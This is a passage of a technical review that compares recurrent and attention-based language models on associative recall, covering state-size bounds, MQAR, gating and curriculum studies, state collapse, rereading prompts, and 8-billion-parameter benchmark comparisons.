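| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than the transformer did, so its entire deficit came from recall. The share of a model's deficit that comes from recall is its gap in loss on the recall tokens, multiplied by 0.064 and divided by its gap on all tokens. Arora and colleagues report an average share of 82%, with values from about 40% for a convolution without gates to 100% for RWKV. The 82% is a rough figure, because the paper reports 98% for Hyena while the perplexities in its table give about 65%.

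More parameters did not make up for Hyena's weaker recall. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had 3.43.

An intervention provides better evidence than the shares. Researchers started with a simple gated convolution model of about 350 million parameters, which had a perplexity of 5.98 on recall tokens. They added three attention layers that acted only on tokens that had already occurred in the text, and perplexity on recall tokens fell to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. When the same layers acted on randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity on recall tokens was 6.17.

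These results came as a surprise, because gated convolutions had solved the synthetic recall tests of the time perfectly. Those tests asked one question per text, always at the same position, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. *Zoology* replaced them with multi-query associative recall, usually shortened to MQAR. The model reads pairs of keys and values and then has to supply the value for several keys:

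`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Transformers with two layers and vectors of 64 entries solved the task at every length. Gated convolutions scored above 90% only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. A convolution's weights are the same for every text, but the distance between a question and its answer changes, so the model needs more entries per vector to cover the possible distances.

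### How recall rises with the size of the state

In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) used MQAR to test directly how memory size affects recall. They trained six kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs, and tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each kind, they changed the number of bytes the model carries forward by varying settings such as vector width or window length. A larger state almost always meant better recall, but recall differed a good deal between designs with states of the same size. Mamba had the best recall for its state size among the existing recurrent designs, while H3 and Hyena did much worse.

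The team's design, Based, did better than Mamba. It combines linear attention over the whole text with sliding-window attention over 64 tokens. Linear attention expands each key into a longer list of features, and the number of features sets the size of the matrix it stores. The sliding window compares nearby tokens exactly, which linear attention seems too imprecise to do.

The team then trained language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. FDA and SWDE test whether a model can extract facts from documents and web pages.

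| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens | FDA | SWDE | SQuAD | Common sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 7.26 | 1.74 | 73.23 | 41.97 | 36.19 | 47.64 |
| Based | 7.43 | 1.87 | 24.41 | 30.83 | 30.46 | 46.68 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 1.96 | 12.89 | 25.93 | 28.20 | 46.84 |

On common-sense questions, which have short inputs, the three models score within a point of each other. On FDA, Mamba scores 60 points lower than the transformer, although its perplexity on all tokens is only 3% higher, so a model can fail at recall with little change in its average loss.

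Whether a larger state would close the gap on real documents is less clear. In versions of Based with about 360 million parameters, Arora and colleagues varied the number of features per key and left the rest of the design unchanged:

| Features per key | Perplexity, recall tokens | FDA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 2.18 | 12.79 | 22.35 |
| 153 | 2.07 | 11.71 | 25.07 |
| 325 | 2.02 | 20.87 | 24.77 |
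| 561 | 2.00 | 12.89 | 26.74 |
| Transformer of similar size | 1.87 | 58.00 | 27.18 |

With 561 features, the matrices are more than twelve times as large as with 45. Perplexity on recall tokens improved at every step, though by less each time, and closed more than half of the gap to the transformer. SQuAD scores came close to the transformer's. FDA scores rose and fell without a trend and ended 45 points below the transformer's. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so the jump to 20.87 may be chance. Perplexity also improves when the model gives the right token a higher probability, even if it still would not choose that token, whereas an extraction test requires the full correct answer.

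### The Impossibility Triangle

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* turns these trade-offs into a general theorem. Zhou claims that no model can have all of the following properties:

- The computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.
- The size of the state does not grow with the length of the text.
- The number of facts that the model can recall, with an error rate of at most ε, grows in proportion to the length of the text.

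The proof is a version of the counting argument that allows for errors. A state of b bits can carry at most b bits of information about the values in the text. By Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, anyone who can guess one of V equally likely values with an error rate of ε must have at least (1 − ε) log2 V − 1 bits of information about it. Since the values are independent, these amounts add up, and

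`n ≤ b / ((1 − ε) log2 V − 1)`

Allowing the Gated DeltaNet layer to get 5% of its ten-digit numbers wrong raises its ceiling only slightly, from about 266,000 to about 290,000.

The paper's central conclusion is sound, but the conflict is between two properties, not three as the title suggests. The proof uses the limit on the state and the demand for recall, but not the limit on computation. A model with a fixed-size state fails when the amount it must recall keeps growing, however much it computes on each token.

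Zhou gives an example meant to show that a model with a small state can achieve perfect recall if it does enough computation. The model keeps the whole text on disk and rereads it for each question. But the theorem assumes that a model answers from its state alone. Either the disk counts as part of the state, which then grows with the text, or the theorem does not cover this model. The paper supports the first reading elsewhere by counting an external database as state. Developers can recover text that a model has discarded by giving it access to the original, but not by adding computation alone.

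Two technical steps need repair. The test in the theorem draws n different keys from a vocabulary of V tokens, so n cannot exceed V, and even with full attention the number of recalled pairs could not keep growing with the text. Keys made of several tokens would solve this. The denominator can also be negative at error rates ε below 1 − 1/V, where the paper claims it is always positive. With V = 32 and ε = 0.9, it is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, and the formula gives no limit. A sharper form of Fano's inequality subtracts ε log2(V − 1) and the entropy of the error rate from log2 V. The result is positive over the whole range, so the conclusion still holds.

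The assumption that values are random limits the theorem more in practice. Zhou acknowledges that natural text is redundant, and that a model that exploits this redundancy can recall more than the formula allows for random data. Consistent with this, Mamba does better on ordinary prose than on shuffled words.

The paper's experiments add little support for the bound. They used two-layer models with vectors of 64 entries, a vocabulary of 32 and at most 16 pairs. The formula gives a ceiling of about 18,700 pairs for Mamba, so no model could have reached even 0.1% of it in these tests. The experiments do show again that designs with states of the same size can differ in recall. In texts of 64 tokens, gated linear attention recalled four pairs and Mamba recalled one.

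Two groups proved limits of this kind in 2024, although the 2026 paper states that no formal proof had appeared before. Jelassi and colleagues proved that copying requires a state that grows with the text, and Arora and colleagues proved the same for MQAR. The 2026 paper adds an explicit formula with an error rate and a classification of 52 designs.

### What still holds for newer recurrent layers

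The counting bound applies to any model that answers from a fixed-size state, so it covers Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7 as well as the designs from 2023. It also covers Titans, which stores text by adjusting the weights of a small neural network as it reads. Zhou points out that these weights are the state, and that their number and precision limit how much they can store.

The explanation in *Zoology* applies less well to newer layers, which compute keys, decay and write strength from each token. It concerned convolutions whose weights do not depend on the content of the text, so the 82% figure describes an older generation. Deficits on retrieval tasks also look smaller today. The Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters was 28 points behind its transformer on average across FDA, SWDE and SQuAD, whereas Yang and colleagues found a gap of 6.4 points for Gated DeltaNet at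 the same size. The two comparisons used different sets of tasks and different amounts of training, so the better layer may explain only part of the difference.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared newer layers with states of exactly equal size. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the models are tiny, with one layer, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. Each model read 8, 16 or 32 pairs and had to fill in the missing values. Some versions had a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it and which the authors do not count toward the recurrent state.

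| Layer | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet with short convolution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| RWKV-7 without it | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.653 |
| Mamba-2 with it | 1.000 | 0.758 | 0.592 |
| DeltaNet without it | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| Gated DeltaNet without it | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.518 |
| Mamba-2 without it | 0.582 | 0.230 | 0.151 |

The scores for 32 pairs are averages over 10 or 20 training runs, and most of the others come from three runs. A model that picked one of the listed values at random would score about 0.07.

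Recall still falls as the number of pairs grows, as it did for older designs. The short convolution matters more than the choice between the delta rule and simple decay. At 32 pairs, it raises recall by about 0.45 in both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. It probably helps because a value arrives one token after its key, and the layer has to combine the two before it can store them as a pair. Comparing a layer that has the convolution with one that lacks it can therefore mislead readers about the effect of the update rule.

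Training settings also matter. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose from 0.518 to 0.870. The official implementation of Mamba-2 scored 0.867, compared with 0.592 for Boesch and Wee's own version, and reached 0.955 after tuning. None of these models was close to the counting bound. The 32 values carry about 150 bits, less than 1% of what 1,024 numbers hold at 16 bits each. When Boesch and Wee enlarged the state sixteenfold, every layer solved every version of the task.

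## Why recurrent models retrieve less than their state could hold

Recurrent models fail at recall long before they reach the counting bound. The bound depends only on the size of the state, but what a model stores and erases depends on its training. Training on ordinary text only weakly rewards storing exact items, because knowing the topic helps predict many more tokens than recalling an exact item does.

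A word-list test in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. Two hybrid models read a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and were asked whether it contained "sleep". Both correctly answered no when they could use only their KV cache, but they often answered yes when they could use only their recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, they rarely answered yes for absent words unrelated to the list, but a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight" could lead to a false yes for "sunlight". The state seems to have kept the theme of the list and fragments of its words. In a hybrid, though, full attention can supply the exact words, so the recurrent layers had less need to store them than those of a fully recurrent model.

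### A phone book with the question first

In the usual phone-book test, the question comes last, so the model has to store every number. If the prompt names the person before the list, the model needs to keep only one ten-digit number, or about 33 bits. This reversed order, used in a 2024 experiment on 8-billion-parameter models, helped Mamba and Mamba-2, but they remained behind the transformer. Their accuracy still fell as the book grew, even when it was shorter than their training length of 4,096 tokens.

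*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) looked for the cause in two Mamba-2 models: an 8-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. The state of a single layer in either model holds 1,048,576 numbers, which is ample room for 33 bits, but accuracy still declined as the book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the entry the model would need more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long books, although accuracy still fell with length. The extra word adds at most two tokens, and the model has to store the same number either way. Many of the Nvidia model's failures must therefore come from not treating the right entry as important when it reads it.

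The Mamba-2 formula given earlier leaves out a detail that matters here. In each head, one number, Δ_t, controls both how much of the old state survives and how strongly the layer writes the new token:

`S_t = exp(−a Δ_t) S_(t-1) + Δ_t v_t k_t^T`

The layer computes the selection gate Δ_t from the current token, and a is a positive number learned in training. If a is 1 and Δ_t is 2, the layer keeps 14% of the old matrix and writes the new token strongly. If Δ_t is 0.01, it keeps 99% and writes almost nothing. To retain a phone number, the model needs large gates on the ten digits and small ones on all later entries.

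Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values on these ten digits when the entry was marked, then inserted them while the model read the same book without the mark. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version. Inserting the unmarked values into the marked version lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates on the ten digits by a large enough constant made accuracy nearly perfect, while shrinking them brought it close to zero. The rest of the model can evidently carry the number through the remaining entries and read it out at the end. These interventions help diagnose the problem but don't fix it, because the researchers had to know in advance which ten tokens mattered.

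They attribute the poor gates to information about the question arriving too many layers late. Each layer computes its gates from the token's vector as output by the layer below. In the lowest layers, a digit's vector contains little beyond the digit and its neighbours. It gains information about a name that appeared hundreds of tokens earlier only as it passes through the layers, which add that information from their states.

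The team trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish the last digit of the wanted number from the last digits of other numbers. The classifiers could do this within one or two layers with the mark, but needed nearly ten to reach their best accuracy without it. Classifiers trained only on the gates improved even later, over roughly another ten layers. But when the team corrected the gates in more and more layers, starting from the bottom, accuracy rose mainly as the early and middle layers were corrected. Some layers that matter for storing the number therefore process it before their gates can reflect the question.

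The gate exchanges are stronger evidence than the classifiers, which show only that the information is present. Both results come from tests of two Mamba-2 models on artificial lists. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay comes from the design, which computes each gate from a single token's vector, or from training that rewards attention to nearby text. Training probably matters a good deal, because when Jelassi and colleagues trained small recurrent models with the question placed first, the models solved the task perfectly. Gated DeltaNet also computes its gates from single tokens, so it might have the same delay, but its writes can replace old content more selectively.

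### Distractors and the training signal

Boesch and Wee found a similar failure in their tiny models and removed it by changing only the training. Their comparison at equal state size tested both the short convolution and the correction step in RWKV-7, which works much like the delta rule. At 32 pairs, the correction step raised recall from 0.382 to 0.702 without the convolution, but only from 0.958 to 0.992 with it. Adding decay to DeltaNet, which gives Gated DeltaNet, made no measurable difference over 20 runs of each model. The first three runs had suggested that decay lowered recall by 0.32, and the paper's discussion still lists that figure.

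In the distractor test, each text contained four pairs, then irrelevant tokens, then a question about one pair. All models had two layers.

| Model | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gated DeltaNet with short convolution | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Guessing would score 0.019. The models already fail completely at 64 tokens, even though a single layer of the same Gated DeltaNet design had recalled 32 pairs with 98% accuracy. This doesn't fit a state that is too small, which should make recall decline gradually as the number of pairs rises, or decay, which should make recall worse on longer texts than on short ones. Boesch and Wee conclude that the models never learned which tokens to keep. Training corrected them on only one token, at the end of each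 text, which gave the write gates almost no guidance.

They then varied the distance between the pairs and the question at random during training, from zero to the full distance, and tested at the full distance. With this curriculum, the same architecture could reach 1.000, but not reliably, as seven of ten training runs scored above 0.8. When the team instead kept the distance fixed and asked about all four pairs in each text, only one of ten runs scored above 0.8. These models read the text in both directions. A version that reads only from left to right, as language models do, succeeded in five of ten runs with both changes combined.

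Longer texts needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine runs, but increasing the distance gradually succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance gradually on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, while increasing it only when accuracy stayed above 0.6 succeeded in all six. The curriculum requires specially built training texts, but not a larger state or extra computation when the model is used.

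It is less clear that the skill carries over to real documents. Boesch and Wee also converted transformer language models into recurrent models. With these, the schedule based on accuracy succeeded in all three runs at 1.7 billion parameters and two of three at 8 billion. But every converted model that solved the task fell to chance on tokens outside the range it had trained on, because it had learned to retrieve particular symbols rather than to look things up in general.

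### Learning rates and the shape of the model

A recurrent model can also fail because of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Okpekpe and Orvieto (*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, 2025) trained more than 3,000 small models on MQAR and copying. Attention models succeeded across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range, which the widely spaced rates in *Zoology* could miss. After a finer search, a two-layer Mamba solved MQAR on texts with many more tokens than its vectors had entries. Hyena also improved, but with narrow vectors it still did much worse than attention.

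The results on copying also depended on the shape of the model:

| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba can therefore look incapable or perfect at the same parameter count, depending on whether researchers add layers or widen the existing ones. A Mamba layer's state grows in proportion to the width of its vectors. The 24-layer model fails even though, if the other settings are the same, it has about 45% more total state than the wide 12-layer one. But each of its layers has a smaller state, which may explain the failure if one layer has to store most of the string.

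Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that recurrent models and transformers differ mainly in how well training works, and much less in what they can express. Their results support this for tasks that fit easily into the state, but don't affect the counting bound. All their tasks were synthetic, so it is unclear how much a language model would gain from better tuning. A fine search over learning rates takes many training runs, which few developers could afford for a model with billions of parameters.

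The two groups got conflicting results for models without the short convolution. When Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it from a tuned one-layer Mamba, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Boesch and Wee's version of Mamba-2 without it scored no higher than 0.172 at the three learning rates they tried. The experiments used different layers and model sizes, and three rates could easily miss a narrow range that works, so the conflict is unresolved.

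DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates nearly as well as attention did, probably because it has no decay, according to Okpekpe and Orvieto. In Mamba, the factors that make an old item fade also shrink the training signal that would teach the model to keep it. If a layer retains 95% of its state at each token, only about two millionths of the signal reaches back 256 tokens. A model that forgets quickly at the start of training therefore has little opportunity to learn to retain more.

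### Texts longer than those in training

Mamba-2 can also forget too little. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba-2 models by hiding a five-digit number in repetitive text and asking them to return it. The models had trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest were almost perfect up to that length, but beyond 16,000 tokens accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number was close to the end. With ordinary decay, a model should lose old items but still find recent ones. This failure, often called state collapse, means that old content was drowning out the new.

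The decay values explain how this happens. In some heads, more than 99.7% of the first token's strength remained after 8,000 tokens. Memory collisions accumulate when a layer forgets so little. Beyond the training length, the state values in some heads also grew sharply, mostly in a few columns, producing states that never occurred in training.

Forcing the models to forget improved their predictions on long texts without any retraining. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and the strength of every write by 0.75. The change to the decay looks tiny, but it removes an additional 56% of an item's strength after 8,192 tokens and 96% after 32,768. The weaker writes made predictions on short texts worse. Another method subtracts from the current state whatever remains of the state r tokens ago:

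`S_t − (α_(t-r+1) × … × α_t) S_(t-r)`

The state is a weighted sum of everything the layer has written, so subtracting the older tokens' contribution leaves exactly that of the last r tokens. This requires keeping and updating two states, which roughly doubles memory and recurrent computation, and the model loses access to the older tokens.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to training texts too short for the size of the state. A model that is never trained on more text than its state can hold can reach a low loss without learning to forget. They trained a model with 370 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens and tested it at intervals during training. Retrieval improved within 512 tokens but got worse beyond that length.

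Longer training texts prevented this. For models with up to 370 million parameters, the team fitted the minimum length needed as

`T = 5.172 N − 4.469`

where T is in thousands of tokens and N is the size of the state in millions of numbers. For the 370-million-parameter model, which has a state of about 12.6 million numbers, this gives roughly 61,000 tokens. Enlarging a state without lengthening the training texts can therefore make a model worse at long documents. The remedy raises the cost of training but adds nothing to the cost of use.

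When trained on longer texts, the same model found the five-digit number with almost perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens. This is consistent with the counting bound, because more repetitive filler adds almost nothing to store. The study didn't cover newer layers that can overwrite individual items, such as Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, and the formula may not hold for them.

### Reading the text twice

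A user can help an existing recurrent model by giving it the document and the question twice. On the second reading, the model already has the question in its state, so it can select what to keep. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage with the task of finding an item that appears in both of two lists. If a list of 1,000 items comes before a list of five, the model has to store all 1,000 items, whereas it has to store only five if the short list comes first. Repeating both lists puts the short list before a copy of the long one, whichever came first. They prove that a variant of Based, their earlier recurrent design, can then solve the task with a state that grows only with the length of the shorter list.

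They tested this on six tasks that require finding information in a supplied text. The following models all have 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Average score, one reading | Average score, two readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

Mamba gains 11.8 points when it reads the input twice, which brings it within 1.3 points of a transformer that reads once. But the transformer gains almost as much from a second reading, because in a single reading the document comes before the question, so the document's tokens can't take the question into account. When both models read twice, Mamba's deficit shrinks only from 13.1 to 11.3 points. Rereading is therefore a good way to improve a recurrent model, but here it recovers little of the capability lost to the restriction. The paper gives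 an average gain of 11.0 points for 16 recurrent models, but two of the 16 in its table are transformers. The other 14 gain 11.3 points on average.

Repeating the prompt doubles the tokens the model must read before it answers but leaves the size of the state unchanged. Arora and colleagues report that the method still processed prompts of 32,000 tokens 11.9 times as fast as a standard fast implementation of full attention. However, their accuracy tests used documents of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition, so they don't show how much rereading helps with long texts. On the second reading, the model has already seen the question when it reaches the document. This is also true in the reversed phone book, where Mamba-2 often fails to store the right entry.

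They also trained a new design that processes the prompt without strict left-to-right order. It reached 99% of a transformer's average quality with 360 million parameters and 96% with 1.3 billion. The design avoids repeating the prompt but requires training a new model.

Rereading works because the full text still exists outside the model. An external tool could also store the document, or the model's notes, in a file and return individual lines on request. The model's state would then have to hold only the question, the current request and the latest result. Notes kept in the model's own running text would help less, because they enter the same fixed-size state and can be lost from it. Each request would give the model more tokens to write and read, and the file would grow with the text. The model would also have to learn when to search and what to ask for.

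## Fully recurrent models on general language benchmarks

In matched comparisons of small models, recurrent models kept up with transformers on short common-sense questions but fell behind on recall. Until 2024, such comparisons covered only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and less than 1 trillion training tokens, so it was unclear whether this pattern would hold at larger scale.

### Nvidia's comparison at 8 billion parameters

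Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The models had 8.15 to 8.53 billion parameters and used the same training settings, including a text length of 4,096 tokens. The team then trained a new transformer and a new Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. They left out Mamba because it had trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

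The first score column below averages five tests of common sense and school science: WinoGrande, PIQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. MMLU consists of exam questions with four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Training tokens | Five common tests | MMLU, no worked examples | MMLU, five worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.87 | 38.32 | 46.28 |
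| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.07 | 28.63 | 28.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.56 | 28.94 | 29.19 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.14 | 45.69 | 50.07 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.63 | 47.25 | 48.70 |

The recurrent models did no worse than the transformer on the five common tests, whether trained on 1.1 trillion or 3.5 trillion tokens. On MMLU with five examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the transformer after the shorter training and 1.37 points behind after the longer training. Without examples, it was slightly ahead after the longer training.

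The number of tokens may not explain all of this improvement, because the longer runs also used four times the batch size and three times the peak learning rate. Still, progress within the longer runs suggests that the skill develops late in training. A hybrid trained with the same settings trailed the transformer on MMLU until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the fully recurrent Mamba-2 trailed that hybrid throughout.

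On a broader set of 12 tasks, after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 54.69 and the transformer 53.17. Apart from MMLU with examples, Mamba-2 was behind only on RACE and SQuAD, by less than 2 points each. Both ask questions about a supplied passage. But PubMedQA also supplies a text, the abstract of a medical paper, and Mamba-2 was 6 points ahead there, so a short passage evidently doesn't hinder it much.

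### Why a multiple-choice question needs recall

MMLU looks like a test of knowledge, so a 17-point gap could mean that the recurrent models had learned fewer facts. To check this, Waleffe and colleagues put the same questions to the 1.1-trillion-token models in three formats. In the standard one, the prompt lists four lettered answers and the model's choice is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. The second format also lists the answers but compares the probabilities of their full text. In the third, called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the model never sees the four answers side by side. These are the scores with five worked examples:

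| Format | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers listed, model picks a letter | 46.28 | 28.00 | 29.19 |
| Answers listed, model picks a text | 46.64 | 29.17 | 30.68 |
| Answers not listed (cloze) | 39.24 | 39.28 | 38.17 |

The gap almost disappears in the cloze format. The recurrent models had apparently learned roughly as many of the facts as the transformer, but could not use them when the prompt listed the answer choices.

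Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and lists four options: A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus and D. Mercury. A model that knows the answer is Jupiter must still find Jupiter in the list, retrieve its letter and write B, much like looking up a person's number in a phone book with four entries. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that recurrent models have trouble routing what they know about each answer into a single letter, a step that attention handles well.

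The letters can't be the whole problem, though, because the recurrent models did almost as badly when they had to pick an answer's text instead. Mamba-2 scored 7 to 9 points lower when the answers were listed than when they weren't, while the transformer scored about 7 points higher. The size of the state can't explain this either, since four short answers take up very little of it. It is more likely that the model had not yet learned what to store and look up, as with the tiny models that failed on distractors. This would also explain why longer training helped so much.

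Worked examples also test recall, because they show the model what kind of answer to give only if it can still use them when it reaches the real question. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, five examples raised the transformer's standard MMLU score by 8.0 points, raised Mamba-2's by 0.3 and lowered Mamba's by 0.6. After 3.5 trillion, the gains were 4.4 points for the transformer and 1.5 for Mamba-2. (The paper's text lists 1.5 as the hybrid's gain, but its tables show that this was Mamba-2's gain and that the hybrid gained 2.1.) So Mamba-2 had learned the format by then, but still gained less from the examples than the transformer did.

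### Which tasks recurrent models can learn from examples

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Controlled studies often test it with classes of functions, such as linear functions. The prompt gives inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that Mamba matched transformers on simple function classes and on more complex language tasks, and did better than S4 and RWKV, two recurrent designs of the time. Probes of its intermediate layers suggested that Mamba works towards its answer much as a transformer does. But according to Waleffe and colleagues, *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), which covers models of up to 77 million parameters, showed limits to Mamba's in-context learning. It proposed a hybrid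 to overcome them.

A fixed-size state should suffice for some functions and not for others. For a linear function, the weights that best fit the examples are

`w = (sum of x_i x_i^T)^(-1) (sum of y_i x_i)`

where x_i is an input and y_i its output. If inputs have 20 entries, the first sum is a matrix of 400 numbers and the second a list of 20. A model that keeps these running totals can discard the examples themselves, whether it has seen thirty or thirty thousand. The second total even has the same form as the matrix that a linear attention layer accumulates. This does not prove that Mamba solves the task this way, but it shows that memory need not limit it.

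A model can't use such a shortcut with arbitrary labels, such as the numbers in HELMET's bank-request task, because it has to store each pairing separately. Nvidia's results on TREC, where the model sorts questions into categories after seeing labelled examples, are consistent with this. The Mamba-2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored 54 and the transformer scored 68. On TriviaQA, which also used examples in the prompt, they scored 77.8 and 83.7. But the prompts in both tests averaged more than 7,000 tokens and the models had trained on sequences of 4,096, so difficulty with long texts may account for part of the gaps.

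### What longer training did not fix

In the phone-book test, the transformer was almost perfect up to its training length. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes when the phone book reached about 500 tokens. After training on 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 still could not reliably give the right number in books of more than 1,000 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several digits correct and in the right place, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". They expected further training on phone books to raise accuracy, but did not try it.

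The next table gives RULER scores at 4,096 tokens for the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, including the hybrid. These scores show more precisely what the fully recurrent models lacked.

| RULER task | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single needle (average of 3) | 91.8 | 93.7 | 98.6 |
| Multi-key needle (average of 3) | 83.8 | 19.8 | 93.7 |
| Multi-value needle | 96.6 | 35.0 | 97.9 |
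| Multi-query needle | 95.1 | 49.1 | 97.6 |
| Variable tracking | 79.2 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| Common words | 36.4 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
| Question answering (average of 2) | 49.4 | 33.6 | 52.6 |

Mamba-2 retrieved a single needle as well as the transformer did, but its score collapsed when the text contained other needles that it had to tell apart. It stayed close to the transformer on variable tracking and on finding common words. Its late improvement on MMLU, where it had nearly caught up with the transformer, did not extend to storing many similar items.

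### The study's own hybrid

Waleffe and colleagues restored some attention layers to see how much that would reduce this deficit. In models with 130 million parameters, loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention. The 8-billion-parameter hybrid has 56 layers: 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 full-attention layers and 28 that process each token separately. Its attention layers use grouped queries with 8 sets of keys and values each, whereas the transformer has 32 attention layers with 32 sets each. The hybrid's KV cache is therefore 1/32 as large.

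After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on all 12 common tasks, by 2.65 points on average. It scored 53.60 on MMLU with examples in the prompt, 3.5 points more than the transformer. It also looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, which were longer than any text it had trained on. A version trained further on texts of 128,000 tokens handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

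Results on longer documents were mixed. After both models trained on another 50 billion tokens, in texts of 16,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 74.2 on RULER and the transformer 62.3. Part of this lead comes from variable tracking, where the transformer scored 7 because it tended to copy the answer from the worked example. Without that task, the hybrid's lead falls from 11.9 points to 6.5. On nine tests with natural documents, the transformer was slightly ahead, 45.2 to 44.6, mostly because it did better on questions that require combining several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where it led by 6.4 points.

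Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the recurrent layers, which must process them before the question. Training may have contributed, because it packed unrelated texts together and could have led these layers to treat them as connected. The hybrid was also more sensitive to wording than the transformer. On Musique, another test with several documents, small changes to the prompt moved the original hybrid's score between 10.6 and 16.2 and the transformer's only between 15.3 and 17.7. Developers have since built much larger hybrids, but researchers have continued to study what recurrence can do without any attention.

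### Matched comparisons since 2024

The most informative newer results on fully recurrent models come from small models that Merrill and colleagues trained before choosing the design of Olmo Hybrid. They used the same data and training setup for a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a pure Mamba-2 at seven sizes. They measured loss in bits per byte on mathematics, code and general questions, where lower is better.

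| Model | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer at all seven sizes, but its lead shrank from 0.075 at the smallest to 0.005 at the largest. Mamba-2 started slightly ahead of the transformer but fell clearly behind as the models grew. At 1 billion parameters, the gap between the two recurrent models was larger than the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer. The models at each size have somewhat different parameter counts, so a gap as small as 0.005 means little.

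It is hard to tell from these runs how larger models would compare. According to the team's fitted curves for average loss on held-out text, a pure Gated DeltaNet with 1 billion parameters needs about 22% more training tokens than a transformer to reach the same loss, while one with 70 billion parameters would need about 40% fewer. The largest model in the fit had about 1 billion parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter figure is a long extrapolation.

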